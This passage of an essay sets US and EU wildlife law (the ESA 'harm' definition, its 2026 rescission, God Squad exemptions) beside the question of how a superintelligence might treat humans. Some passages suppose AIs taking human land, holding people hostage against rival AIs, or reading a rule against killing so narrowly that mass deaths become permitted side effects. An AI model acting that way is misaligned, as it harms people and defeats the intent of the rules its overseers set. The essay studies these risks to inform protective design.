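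This argument depends on gain being the only motive for tormenting anyone. An AI in conflict with another might hurt people to put pressure on a rival that cared about them. Those people would then have a use as hostages.

The reply is that someone who uses others has a reason to maintain at least a very low standard of treatment, while neglect guarantees none. Nobody loses anything when the blackbird starves, and, as Wright observed of settlers, those who don't need people's labour may respond to resistance by killing. Neglect can also be painful. The gliders that survived the felling of their forest mostly wasted away, and people who lost their farms would go hungry and might fight each other for what was left. But neglect also doesn't limit how well people can live. Those on land nobody wants might do very well, and that could include a lot of people if an AI had to give up very little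 to spare humans.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let an ordinary year of life be worth 1 and being dead 0. Suppose that a powerful agent takes people's land and a share *s* of them survive, with lives as good as before. The average is then *s*. If the agent uses people instead, suppose they all survive, but each year is worth only *u*. Being used is better if

u > s

If a quarter of people would survive displacement, being used is better only if it leaves people with lives more than a quarter as good as ordinary ones. If nobody would survive displacement, being used is better as long as it leaves people with lives worth living. If being used would make their lives not worth living, being in the way is better however few survive, provided that the rest die quickly. Slow starvation would make displacement worse, and so would hardship among the survivors.

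Many people think a life can be worth less than nothing. In the 1990s, health economists asked about 3,000 British adults to value states of ill health on the same scale. The worst state, extreme pain and anxiety while unable to leave bed, scored about −0.6. But most of these people were imagining the illness, and patients often rate their own condition higher than healthy people do.

The calculation also assumes that death is bad because it takes away good years, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued. Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because we no longer exist once it comes. If he was right, only the suffering matters, and a quick death is better than even a mildly unpleasant life of service. Few people live as if they believed this. Most enslaved people went on living, though many risked death to escape. This suggests that they valued their lives but thought that being used had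 taken away much of what made those lives good.

Counting future people makes the difference larger. Extinction would prevent all later human lives, good and bad, whereas an agent that wanted human labour might breed far more people than are alive now. If their lives were worth living, some philosophers would count the extra people as a benefit. Leslie Stephen made a version of this argument about animals in 1896, writing that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. The animal rights campaigner Henry Salt replied that you can't do a pig a favour by bringing it into existence, because until then there is no pig to benefit. Even on Stephen's view, the pig gains only if its life is worth living, and breeding pigs or people whose lives are not worth living would make things worse.

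## Does conservation law reach harm that nobody intends?

Shoppers can do little for a blackbird whose wood becomes a car park, so its protection would have to come from the law. Most animal protection laws forbid cruelty or killing, and they suit farms and hunting better than building sites. England's Animal Welfare Act 2006, for example, mostly covers animals that people keep or control. Conservation laws do cover wild animals, but lawyers in the United States have argued for decades over whether the strongest one there, the Endangered Species Act of 1973, forbids unintended harm.

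### How the Endangered Species Act works

The Act protects only species that the government has listed as endangered or threatened, so it would not protect a bird as common as the blackbird. The Fish and Wildlife Service runs it for most land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service runs it for most species in the sea.

Section 7 requires federal agencies to make sure that nothing they carry out, fund or authorise is likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species or destroy its critical habitat. Critical habitat means areas that the government has designated as essential to the species. The duty applies regardless of intent, so engineers planning a federal dam must consult the wildlife agencies before they build, even if they mean no harm to the fish.

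Section 9 forbids anyone, including private landowners, to "take" an endangered animal, and regulations extend this ban to many threatened ones. The Act defines "take" with a list of ten verbs, among them "hunt", "trap", "kill", "wound" and "harm", and the definition also covers attempts.

Since 1982, Section 10 of the Endangered Species Act has allowed permits for take that is incidental to a lawful activity and not its purpose. Applicants must write a conservation plan, reduce and make up for the harm as far as practicable, and show that the take won't appreciably lower the species' chances of survival and recovery in the wild. The first such plan let builders put houses on part of San Bruno Mountain, near San Francisco, in return for protecting most of the mission blue butterfly's habitat there.

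### The old definition of harm

Most of the ten verbs suggest hunting and trapping. "Harm" is vaguer, and in 1975 the Fish and Wildlife Service defined it to include significant damage to the environment that actually injured or killed wildlife. The Service tightened the wording in 1981 because people could have read the first version as banning changes to habitat that injured no animal.

Under the 1981 definition, changing a habitat counted as harming a listed animal if the change was significant and actually killed or injured wildlife by seriously impairing essential behaviour, such as breeding, feeding or sheltering. The National Marine Fisheries Service adopted a similar definition in 1999 and added spawning, rearing and migrating.

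The definition did not depend on purpose. In Hawaii, the state kept wild sheep and goats on Mauna Kea for hunters, and the animals ate the trees that a small bird called the palila needs for food and nests. In 1979 a federal judge found that the state was "taking" the palila and ordered it to remove the sheep and goats, even though the harm was a side effect of providing game. In 2022 a judge in Oregon stopped a timber company from clear-felling the nesting woodland of marbled murrelets, seabirds that lay their eggs on the mossy branches of old trees.

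Few landowners ended up in court. The definition's larger effect was to give them a reason to apply for permits. Endangered Species Law and Policy's *Agencies Rescind “Harm” Definition* (2026) describes the definition as the main way the Act affected private activities. Businesses formed to restore habitat for permit holders.

Proving a violation was harder, because somebody had to show that a particular change to habitat had killed or injured animals, which often meant finding out what happened to them afterwards. Quarles, Macleod and Lundquist (1996) concluded that court rulings had already substantially narrowed the cases in which changing habitat on private land could count as take.

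### The Supreme Court in 1995

Landowners and logging companies challenged the definition because protecting the northern spotted owl and the red-cockaded woodpecker was costing them money. Their case, *Babbitt v. Sweet Home*, reached the Supreme Court in 1995, and they lost six to three.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, started from the ordinary meaning of "harm", which is to cause hurt or damage. Someone can do that indirectly and without wanting to. If the word covered only direct attacks, it would add nothing to "wound" and "kill". Stevens also relied on the Act's stated purpose of conserving the ecosystems that endangered species depend on. He added that Congress would have had little reason to allow permits for incidental take in 1982 if only deliberate attacks counted as take. He noted that the challengers wanted the Court to reject the definition in every case,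 even when someone drained a pond knowing that this would wipe out a listed species.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, started from the word "take", which for centuries had meant killing or capturing a wild animal. He thought the nine verbs listed with "harm" all described deliberate acts against particular animals, and he read "harm" the same way. On the majority's reading, he argued, a farmer could "take" fish by ploughing a field if the soil washed into a river, used up the oxygen and kept the fish from breeding. He also pointed out that section 7 mentions habitat and section 9 doesn't. In his view, Congress had dealt with habitat on private land in section 5, which lets the government buy the land.

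Scalia also argued that the definition was unfair. He thought the public should pay if it wanted a forest kept for owls, but the definition made whichever farmer happened to have owls pay instead. He wrote that such a farmer finds his land "conscripted to national zoological use".

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the majority but took the definition to cover only foreseeable harm to identifiable animals. On her reading, someone who drains a pond full of protected fish is clearly responsible for their deaths, but Scalia's ploughing farmer might not be. Scalia also thought that a failure to breed harmed the population and no animal in particular. O'Connor replied that making it impossible for an animal to reproduce injures that animal. This matters because many animals survive the loss of their habitat for a while but stop raising young.

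### The 2026 rule

The Court had upheld the definition as a reasonable reading of the Act, without deciding whether it was the best one. At the time, under *Chevron* deference, judges accepted any reasonable reading an agency gave to an unclear law. The Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, so judges now have to work out the best reading themselves.

The two wildlife agencies then concluded that their own definition was unlawful. Their final rule, *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (Federal Register, 2026), appeared on 14 July and took effect on 14 September. It removed the definition without replacing it. The agencies adopted Scalia's reasoning and added that other parts of the Act, such as the ban on possessing or selling illegally taken animals, make no sense for animals that died because their habitat changed. They also argue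 that they have a constitutional duty to carry out the law as Congress wrote it, and that this duty outweighs the interests of people who had relied on the old definition. They call the restoration businesses' income "regulatory rents".

Critics reply that the last fish of a species die whether someone spears them or fills in their pond. Under the agencies' reading, only the spearing counts as "take". Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group that has threatened to sue, also argues that destroying an animal's home harms the animal. The agencies accept that habitat loss is a significant threat to many listed species, but say that Congress chose to deal with it in other sections of the law.

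The agencies' reading is hardest to reconcile with the 1982 permits. Their example of incidental take is a fishing boat that sets out to catch ordinary salmon and inevitably catches some endangered salmon too. This fits Scalia's test because the crew are trying to catch fish, though not the endangered ones. San Bruno Mountain, which Congress used as its model for the permits, doesn't fit the test, because the builders there weren't trying to catch any butterflies. Congress's choice of that model is strong evidence of what it thought "take" meant in 1982, though the agencies give such evidence little weight because they hold that legislative history "is not the law".

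### What is still forbidden

Early accounts of the rule made it sound milder than it is. *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that companies could log, mine and drill in wildlife habitat as long as the animals themselves weren't killed or injured. The Department of the Interior (2026) announced that it would remain illegal to "directly injure or kill" listed wildlife. A reader could easily conclude that loggers may clear a forest only if they kill no owls.

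The rule's text is inconsistent about what counts as take. In some places the agencies write that it covers actions that cause actual injury or death. In others they limit it, in Scalia's words, to acts "directed immediately and intentionally against a particular animal". *ESA "Harm" Rescission* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Hart, warned in July that this reasoning would narrow the ban on take in cases well beyond habitat destruction.

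On the day the rule took effect, Brian Nesvik, the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service, sent his staff a memo on how to apply it. "Felling a tree is not a take of the bats roosting in it", he wrote, unless someone fells it to kill or capture them. Under the memo, a ship that accidentally hits a whale hasn't taken it either. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Directive Would Allow Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026) lists four things staff must now look for: an affirmative act, an intention to act on an animal, a direct and immediate effect, and a particular animal as the target.

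Nesvik's test is close to Quinn's distinction between direct and indirect agency. As the Service now reads it, section 9 still forbids exploiting or removing listed animals, such as shooting a wolf for its fur or to protect sheep. But it permits harm that is a side effect, even if the person causing it knows exactly which animals will die. One strange result is that a builder needs a permit to catch desert tortoises and move them somewhere safe, because that counts as capture, but apparently doesn't need one to bury them in their burrows while levelling the ground.

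Section 7 requires federal agencies to avoid jeopardising listed species or destroying critical habitat when they log national forests, build dams or approve private projects. A developer who needs a federal permit to fill a wetland therefore can't ignore the listed animals in it. But much private building and logging needs no federal permit or money, and many listed species have no designated critical habitat. The jeopardy test also applies to the species as a whole, so an agency can approve a project that kills some of its members if enough will be left.

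The government has tried to loosen section 7 as well. In March 2026 a federal judge struck down four 2019 regulations on federal consultation and critical habitat, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, but the administration had already proposed similar new rules. The Act also lets a special committee exempt projects altogether.

States can set stricter rules, and some define "take" or "harm" to include damage to habitat. Existing federal permits remain valid, although the agencies accept that some holders may give theirs up to stop paying for conservation.

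### The lawsuits

Environmental groups sued in California and Seattle on the day the rule appeared, and 21 state attorneys general have also sued. On 1 October the Seattle plaintiffs asked to add Nesvik's memo to their case. They say the National Marine Fisheries Service has issued a similar memo (Center for Biological Diversity, *Legal Filing Challenges Trump Move to OK Killing of Endangered Wildlife*, 2026). On 7 October the Justice Department asked judges in northern California and South Carolina to decide four cases in its favour without a trial (Fortozo, *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition*, 2026). These were the first challenges to reach that stage, and the motions were still pending in mid-October.

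The judges will have to decide how much of *Sweet Home* still applies. In *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court said that its older rulings based on *Chevron* still stand. The agencies answer that *Sweet Home* allowed the old definition but didn't require it, and they can cite O'Connor, who wrote that nothing in the ruling stopped them from narrowing it later. That seems right, but the agencies now go further and say the old definition was unlawful. They have to defend that claim against a majority of six justices, none of them still on the Court, who found support for the definition in the Act's wording, purpose and structure.

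The administration has taken the same position on the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, which forbids killing most of America's native birds. In April 2025 the Interior Department's lawyers revived an opinion that the act doesn't cover accidental killing, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

### The European approach

The European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992 treats killing and damage to habitat separately. Under Article 12, member states must ban the deliberate capture, killing or disturbance of listed species, which include all of Europe's bats, and the deliberate destruction of their eggs. They must also ban the "deterioration or destruction of breeding sites or resting places". This last ban omits the word "deliberate", so it also covers unintended damage. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in 2006, when it ruled against Germany for exempting unintended damage caused by officially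 approved projects.

The Court has also given "deliberate" a wide meaning. In another case from 2006, Spanish officials had allowed hunters to set fox snares in an area where otters might live. The Court held that killing is deliberate if someone intends it or at least accepts the possibility of it. Spain still won, partly because the European Commission hadn't proved that otters lived there. In 2021 the Court applied the same test to a landowner near Gothenburg, Sweden, who planned to fell almost all the trees in a forest where protected moor frogs lived. It held that the bans apply to forestry even though a forester's purpose is to get timber.

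Some of the broadest rulings concern the European hamster, a protected species. A developer in Vienna had cleared a building site and destroyed the entrances to hamster burrows. The Court held in 2020 that an empty burrow stays protected if the hamsters are likely enough to return, and in 2021 that a breeding site includes the surroundings the animals need to breed successfully. France had already lost a case in 2011 over hamsters in Alsace. Farmers there had switched to crops such as maize, which gives hamsters little food or cover when they come out of hibernation, and the Court found that France hadn't done enough to stop the damage.

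The table compares the three sets of rules for someone who has no permit or exemption, acts on private land, and affects a protected species.

| What someone does | US, 1981 definition | US, the Service's reading since September 2026 | EU, Article 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots a bat | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fells a tree, knowing that bats are asleep in it | Forbidden if it kills or injures them | Allowed | Forbidden |
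| Fells the tree while the bats are away | Forbidden if bats die or suffer injury as a result | Allowed | Forbidden if the bats are likely to return |
| Ploughs a field, and the soil ruins a spawning ground downstream | Forbidden if it foreseeably kills or injures fish | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Burns coal, which helps to melt the sea ice that seals need | Allowed in practice | Allowed | Allowed in practice |

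The European rules cover only listed species, protect feeding grounds much less than nests and burrows, and let governments grant exceptions. In its assessments for 2013 to 2018, the European Environment Agency found 63% of the species under the directive in poor or bad condition. This suggests that banning damage to nests and burrows can't do much about how farmers use a whole landscape. It doesn't show that the rules have no effect, since many of the species were listed because they were already in trouble.

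### Harm with too many causes

The old American definition had a gap too, because it required linking an injury to whoever had caused it. In 2008 the government listed the polar bear as threatened because its sea ice was melting. It then decided not to use the Act against greenhouse gases, partly because nobody could connect a particular bear's death to a particular power station. Each power station adds very little to the warming, although together they were destroying the bears' habitat.

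Other laws deal with this kind of harm by limiting the total amount that everyone takes or emits. Regulators set a maximum for the water that farms may pump from a river, or for the sulphur that power stations may emit, and divide it among the farms or power stations. A farmer who pumps more than his share breaks the law even if nobody can show that the extra pumping killed any fish.

### What a rule for humans would have to cover

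International law has a similar gap in protecting people. The Genocide Convention of 1948 covers imposing "conditions of life calculated to bring about its physical destruction" on a group, but only if whoever does so intends to destroy the group. An AI-empowered elite that took a region's water to cool its machines would have no such intention, even if most of the people there died. During the Highland Clearances, the law against murder didn't stop landlords from moving families to plots too small to feed them, but a land law eventually helped the crofters.

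The same problem would arise with an instruction to an AI. Suppose its makers train it never to kill a human, and it understands "kill" as Nesvik understands "take". It could cover the world's farmland with solar panels without breaking the rule. The European test would close that gap by extending the rule to deaths that the AI foresees and accepts. But anyone who acts on a large scale accepts some deaths. A government that builds a motorway knows that people will die on it, and few would call that murder. The wider rule would therefore need something like the permits in section 10, and someone to decide how much harm is acceptable and what the AI must do to make up for it.

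Section 7 may be a better model in one respect, because it makes powerful bodies check before they act, whatever their motives. But its jeopardy test would be far too weak for humans, since a few thousand people in a well-run reserve could keep the species going.

Limits on land, water and heat would be easier to apply, because nobody would have to establish what an AI intended or which of its factories caused which deaths. Waste heat, for example, could make the Earth unlivable if AI industry kept growing. In Balbi and Lingam's simple model, waste heat must stay below about 3.3 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface to keep the resulting warming to 1 °C. This limit is roughly 80 times what machines give off today, so it would leave room for a great deal of industry. Competing AIs would have to share the allowance. Similar limits could reserve enough cropland and fresh water for people.

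All of these rules need someone to enforce them. Landowners obey the Endangered Species Act because the state is stronger than they are and because private citizens can sue violators. An elite might control the courts, and nobody might be powerful enough to enforce a rule against a superintelligence. The rule would then work only if the AI's makers had managed to build it into the AI's goals.

Even so, much would depend on who interpreted the rule. The ten verbs that define "take" have not changed since Congress chose them in 1973, but the government's reading of them has. In 1995 the Supreme Court let the government use them to protect the forests where owls live. The Service now reads them as allowing a logger to fell a tree with an owl in it. The agencies took public comments for 30 days before they changed the meaning of "harm", and opponents can still challenge the change in court. People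 might have no way to appeal if an AI began to interpret its own rule against harming them more narrowly.

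## What happens to protection when it becomes expensive?

A government can also escape a protective law by amending it or granting exceptions, and it has the most reason to do so when obeying the law would be expensive. Within five years of passing the Endangered Species Act, the United States faced such a cost to protect a fish about three inches long.

### A dam and a small fish

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power and development agency, started building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. It wanted the reservoir more to attract factories and lakeside homes than to generate electricity. In 1973 the zoologist David Etnier found an unknown fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would cover. The government listed the fish as endangered in 1975, when biologists knew of no other population.

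Local farmers and trout anglers had opposed the dam for years, and the fish's legal protection gave them grounds to sue. Corn and Wyatt (2016), in *The Endangered Species Act*, note that the Act can become the most visible part of a dispute that is really about scarce land or resources.

In *TVA v. Hill*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in June 1978 that TVA could not finish the dam, although it was almost complete and Congress had spent more than $100 million on it. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that section 7 had no exception for such projects and that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, thought it absurd to apply the Act so late in a project and predicted that Congress would soon change the law.

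Congress amended the Endangered Species Act within five months of the Supreme Court ruling that stopped the Tellico Dam. It created the Endangered Species Committee, a group of senior officials who can exempt a project from section 7 of the Act, and told the committee to consider Tellico first. The committee got the nickname "God Squad" from this power to decide whether a species lives. In January 1979 it unanimously refused the exemption. TVA had already spent most of the money, but the committee's staff had calculated that finishing the dam would lose about $700,000 a year, counting the value of the farmland it would flood.

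Tennessee's politicians then added a paragraph to a spending bill that ordered TVA to finish the dam regardless of the Act. The House first accepted the paragraph without debate. President Carter signed the bill in September 1979, and TVA closed the gates in November.

The snail darter lost its river even though protecting it would have saved the public money. Protection was expensive only for the people who expected to gain from the dam, and they had the votes. TVA also bought out more than 300 families for the dam, paying them for land they had no right to keep, and federal marshals evicted the last few who refused to leave.

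The fish survived, mostly for reasons Congress couldn't have counted on. TVA had moved some snail darters to another river, where they bred. Starting in 1980, biologists found more in other streams, and TVA later added oxygen to the water below its dams. The government reclassified the fish as threatened in 1984 and took it off the list in 2022.

In 2025 Ava Ghezelayagh, Thomas Near and colleagues compared the snail darter's DNA and anatomy with those of the stargazing darter, which lives west of the Mississippi, and concluded that the two are the same species. Zygmunt Plater, who argued the fish's case in the Supreme Court, disputes this. The finding might not have changed the ruling, because the 1973 Act also protected separate breeding populations. But it would have made the fish much harder to defend in Congress, even though losing its gravel bed would have harmed it just as much.

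### The committee's record

Exemptions are meant to be hard to get. Normally, someone can apply to the committee only after the wildlife agencies have found that a project would violate section 7. The committee must then find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweigh those of any other course, and that it matters to a whole region or the nation. The committee must also order measures to reduce the harm. At least five members must vote in favour in person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

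| Year | Project | Main species at risk | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Tellico Dam, Tennessee | Snail darter | Refused | Congress exempted the dam |
| 1979 | Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming | Whooping crane | Granted, with conditions | The builders paid for crane habitat |
| 1992 | 44 timber sales, Oregon | Northern spotted owl | Granted for 13 sales | The government dropped its request after a lawsuit |
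| 2026 | Oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico | Rice's whale | Granted | Challenges continue in the appeals courts |

The committee's 2026 decision was its third exemption and its first for reasons of national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), though some accounts describe it as the first exemption of any kind. Applicants in three other cases gave up before the committee decided, according to the Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)* (2017).

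The committee's two exemptions before 2026 did little damage. At Grayrocks, the power companies had already agreed to limit their water use and put $7.5 million into a trust for the cranes, and the committee made that agreement a condition of the exemption. In Oregon, an appeals court ordered an inquiry into whether the White House had improperly lobbied committee members, and the next administration abandoned the timber sales.

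### Oil and Rice's whale

Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf of Mexico. Biologists recognised it as a separate species in 2021, and a 2022 US government assessment estimated that 51 were left. The whales rest near the surface at night, where ships can hit them, and this harm is clearly a side effect of shipping.

American officials use a formula to estimate how many marine mammals people can kill each year while still letting a population recover:

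A = N × (R / 2) × F

where A is the number of deaths a year, N is a cautious estimate of the population (34 for Rice's whale), R is the fastest rate at which it could grow (4% a year for whales), and F is a safety factor (0.1 for endangered species). The answer is 0.068, or about one whale every 15 years.

In May 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that the Gulf's oil and gas programme was likely to jeopardise the species through ship strikes. It also identified a way to prevent this, using technology to help ships avoid the whales. Environmental groups sued because they thought the analysis understated the danger, while Louisiana and the oil industry sued because they thought it was overstated.

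Under a separate provision of the Act, the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. The Act doesn't define national security or specify what evidence the secretary needs. On 13 March 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth made such a finding for all oil and gas exploration, development and production under the federal programme in the Gulf.

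Hegseth argued for exempting Gulf oil and gas activities because of the risk of lawsuits. If a court threw out the wildlife agencies' analysis, he reasoned, drilling might have to stop, which would raise energy prices, weaken the armed forces and help countries such as Iran and Russia. He accepted that drilling faced no halt at the time, but argued that national security required the government to remove the threat without waiting to see whether it came true, according to *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, an analysis from Harvard's environmental law programme.

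The committee met on 31 March and voted unanimously. *Don’t let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species* (Wyner, 2026), a campaign page from an environmental group, reports that the meeting lasted about 15 minutes. Courthouse News reported that every member called the exemption mandatory once Hegseth had made his finding.

Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), federal agencies no longer have to consult the wildlife agencies about these activities or avoid jeopardising a species. Killing a listed animal in the course of the work no longer counts as a violation. The exemption covers existing leases and new ones up to 2029. Since the government expects a lease to last 40 years, some of the exempted drilling could continue into the late 2060s.

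The committee also ordered existing measures to reduce harm to continue. Harvard EELP points out that it is unclear how anyone would enforce this, because the exemption removed the section that the measures came from. Nearly three weeks later, environmentalists still weren't sure which protections applied, according to E&E News' *What God Squad exemption*. A separate law, the Marine Mammal Protection Act, still covers the whales.

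Defenders of the exemption say that Congress deliberately wrote it into the Act. Green Building Law Update's *God Squad Exempts Gulf Oil from Endangered Species Act* (2026) calls the exemption an application of the law, not an erosion of it. That may prove correct legally, but there is little evidence that protecting the whales was costing much. Earthjustice's *Gulf Environmental Groups Sue Trump Administration*, a statement from lawyers for some of the plaintiffs, says that the government hadn't refused any oil or gas permits in the Gulf because of the Act. Drilling companies had recently told a court that the protections weren't disrupting their work.

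A sudden halt to drilling also seems unlikely. When a Maryland judge threw out the previous analysis in August 2024, she delayed her ruling's effect until May 2025 so that the agency could write a new one, and drilling never had to stop. The ordinary route to an exemption was probably closed, since the wildlife agency had found a reasonable alternative. The government got around this by treating the risk of an expensive ruling as an actual expense, which let it use lawsuits meant to protect the whales as its reason for removing their protection.

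### The lawsuits over the Gulf

The exemption soon ended disputes about how much protection the whales needed. In April a Louisiana judge withdrew an order for the fisheries service to redo its study of the whales (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After ‘God Squad’ Action*). On 24 June Judge Deborah Boardman in Maryland dismissed the environmental groups' challenge to the same study as moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer make any difference (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). Noe, Petersen and colleagues explain that the exemption had left the two sides with no live dispute (2026, *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*).

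Conservation groups have also challenged the exemption itself. They argue that the committee skipped the required application and hearing, that it can exempt a particular project but not a whole industry's future plans, and that Hegseth's finding had no rational basis. District judges dismissed three such cases on 16, 20 and 23 November. In the last, Judge Rudolph Contreras held that only appeals courts can review the committee's exemptions (Mike-DefendAnimals, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction*). He didn't decide whether the exemption was lawful. Other challenges are before the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

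Congress could also settle the matter, as it did at Tellico. Some House Democrats have introduced a bill to restore the Gulf protections. A House committee has reported on another bill, which would expand the exemption process.

### Counting costs before there is a conflict

Besides granting exemptions when a project conflicts with protection, a government can avoid the conflict by protecting less land to begin with. After *TVA v. Hill*, Congress told the wildlife agencies to consider economic costs when designating critical habitat. It allowed them to leave out an area if the benefits of excluding it outweighed the benefits of including it, unless the exclusion would cause the species to go extinct.

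On 17 July 2026, three days after the rule on harm appeared, the Fish and Wildlife Service announced two rules that give more weight to the costs of protection. One expands the list of economic, security and other effects that officials should consider when they decide which areas to exclude from protection, according to *Trump admin gives economic interests more sway over wildlife protections* (Stevenson, 2026). Defenders of Wildlife says officials will have to exclude areas because of possible economic harm, which would give companies "effective veto authority".

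Under the other July rule, species listed as threatened no longer automatically receive the protections given to endangered species. The Service plans to write a separate rule for each threatened species, and these rules can let developers damage habitat. Separate rules could suit a species that needs only one or two specific protections, but they also allow bargaining over every species' protections while it is still common enough to be fairly easy to save.

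Comparing the costs and benefits of protecting a forest is less neutral than it sounds, because the costs are much easier to express in money. A timber company knows roughly what its trees are worth, but nobody knows what an extra thousand hectares is worth to an owl, or what the owl's survival is worth to the public.

The European Union's Habitats Directive has a stricter test. Under Article 6(4), a government may approve a project that damages a protected site only if there is no alternative and the project serves an overriding public interest, which can be economic. It must also compensate for the damage, usually by creating or restoring similar habitat elsewhere. For the rarest species and habitats, the government can rely on an economic reason only after asking the European Commission for an opinion.

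In 2000 the European Commission accepted Germany's case for filling in about 170 hectares of a protected tidal bay near Hamburg. Airbus wanted the land to expand its factory for the giant A380 airliner, and the authorities promised new wetlands elsewhere. Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021, but the bay is still smaller. The new wetlands may have helped birds of the same species, which is what the EU directive requires, but not necessarily the birds that used to feed in the bay.

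Governments can also ignore the test for long enough to make it irrelevant. Portugal built a motorway through a protected area for steppe birds without properly considering other routes. By the time it lost in the EU's Court of Justice in 2006, the road was already open. Lawmakers can also change what counts as overriding. Since 2023, EU law has generally presumed that wind and solar farms serve an overriding public interest. That may be sensible, since climate change also destroys habitat, but nobody could have predicted it from the text of Article 6(4).

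### Few extinctions and few recoveries

The Endangered Species Act has worked well at preventing extinctions. The government lists about 1,700 U.S. species and has removed only about 32 after concluding they were extinct. Several of those had probably died out before they were protected. The Scioto madtom, a small catfish from Ohio, was listed in 1975, but nobody had seen one since 1957.

In 2019 Noah Greenwald and colleagues estimated that about 291 more species would have gone extinct by then without the Endangered Species Act. The team had to assume how quickly unprotected species disappear, and some of its members work for the Center for Biological Diversity, which sues to get species listed. But even if the true figure were half as large, the Act would have prevented many more extinctions than have happened under it.

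Abel Valdivia and colleagues measured population trends directly and found that 18 of 23 marine mammal populations and 6 of 8 sea turtle populations grew significantly after listing. Many of these animals, like the sei whale, had declined because of hunting or fishing and still had their habitat, so the results provide little evidence about recovery from habitat destruction.

In 2005, Martin Taylor and colleagues looked at 1,095 listed species of all kinds. Species that had had designated critical habitat for at least two years were more than twice as likely to be improving in the late 1990s as species without it. Officials may have designated habitat for species that already had better prospects, so the designation may explain only part of the difference.

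Critics of the Act emphasise how few species leave the list. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in July that nearly 97% of all species ever listed are still on it. This is consistent with the low number of extinctions, because a species that survives without recovering stays listed. Protection also tends to start late. David Wilcove and colleagues found that for species listed between 1985 and 1991, the median population when protection began was about 1,000 for vertebrates and fewer than 120 for plants. A tree that takes decades to mature can hardly recover from so few in the time the Act has existed.

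### 88,290 consultations

The law appears to have achieved this while blocking almost no projects. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li of Defenders of Wildlife examined the Fish and Wildlife Service's records of 88,290 consultations under section 7, from January 2008 to April 2015. Officials handled 81,461 informally, half of those within 13 days. The other 6,829 went to formal consultation, which took a median of 62 days. Only two ended in a finding of jeopardy, and no project was stopped or extensively changed as a result.

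One explanation is that sparing wildlife is usually cheap. A road builder can fell trees in winter, when the bats are away, or move a culvert so fish can get through. Many builders probably make such changes before they consult anyone, because they know what the Service will ask for. Some bad projects may never reach the Service because their backers expect them to fail review. Neither effect would show up in Malcom and Li's data, so the Act may influence building much more than the absence of blocked projects implies.

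The other explanation is that the Service seldom asks for anything expensive. Its own regulations require any alternative to be economically feasible and to achieve the project's purpose, so an official who thinks a dam shouldn't exist can't propose "no dam" as an alternative. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 64 consultations in which the Service had required reports on what happened to the animals. It found that 63% of the files lacked some or all of these reports, without which the Service can't know whether its cheap adjustments worked.

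Judging projects separately also makes large losses easy to approve. Suppose each project destroys 1% of a species' remaining habitat, which officials reasonably consider too little to threaten its survival. After 50 such projects, the species has about 61% of its original habitat left (0.99^50). The Service is supposed to take earlier losses into account, but it needs good records to do so.

Each explanation is probably true of some projects. The Service usually finds a cheap adjustment if one exists, but otherwise it seems more likely to accept the damage than to forbid the project. That would produce roughly the Act's record of few extinctions and many species that stay rare. Malcom and Li's data also leave out the National Marine Fisheries Service, which has been more willing to find jeopardy. When it found jeopardy for Rice's whale, it proposed measures that were feasible under its own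 rules, but the government still exempted the whole industry.

### Who pays and who decides

The government sometimes keeps protecting a species at great expense, as it did with the northern spotted owl. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, judges stopped most logging in the national forests where the owls live, partly under other environmental laws. Federal timber harvests in the region fell by more than 80%, and many mill towns never recovered. The committee tried to restore some of the harvest with its 1992 exemption, but failed. The owls have continued to decline, largely because barred owls have moved into their forests.

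Protection was less stable in the Klamath Basin, on the border of Oregon and California. In the drought of 2001, the government shut off irrigation water to most of the farms in a federal project to protect two species of sucker fish in a lake and coho salmon in the river below. Farmers lost crops, and some forced open the canal gates. The next year was also dry, but the government gave the farmers their water. That September, more than 30,000 salmon died of disease in the low, warm river. Most were Chinook, which the Endangered Species Act did not protect there.

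The size of the cost doesn't explain these outcomes very well. Protecting the owls meant giving up valuable timber, while leaving the Tellico Dam unfinished would have saved money. It seems to matter more whether the people who pay for protection can also end it. The judges who protected the owls didn't own sawmills, and most voters who liked old forests lived in cities, where protection cost them little. Tellico's supporters could change the law themselves. In the Gulf, the government wanted more oil and could itself declare that it needed an exemption to get it.

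A superintelligence would have to use its own resources to spare humans, and it would also decide whether to keep doing so. An elite that controlled the government would be in a similar position. Decades of protection might therefore be weak evidence of what would happen to people once someone wanted the land under their city. Similarly, the 88,290 consultations are weak evidence of what would happen to a species like the snail darter when protecting it would block a dam.

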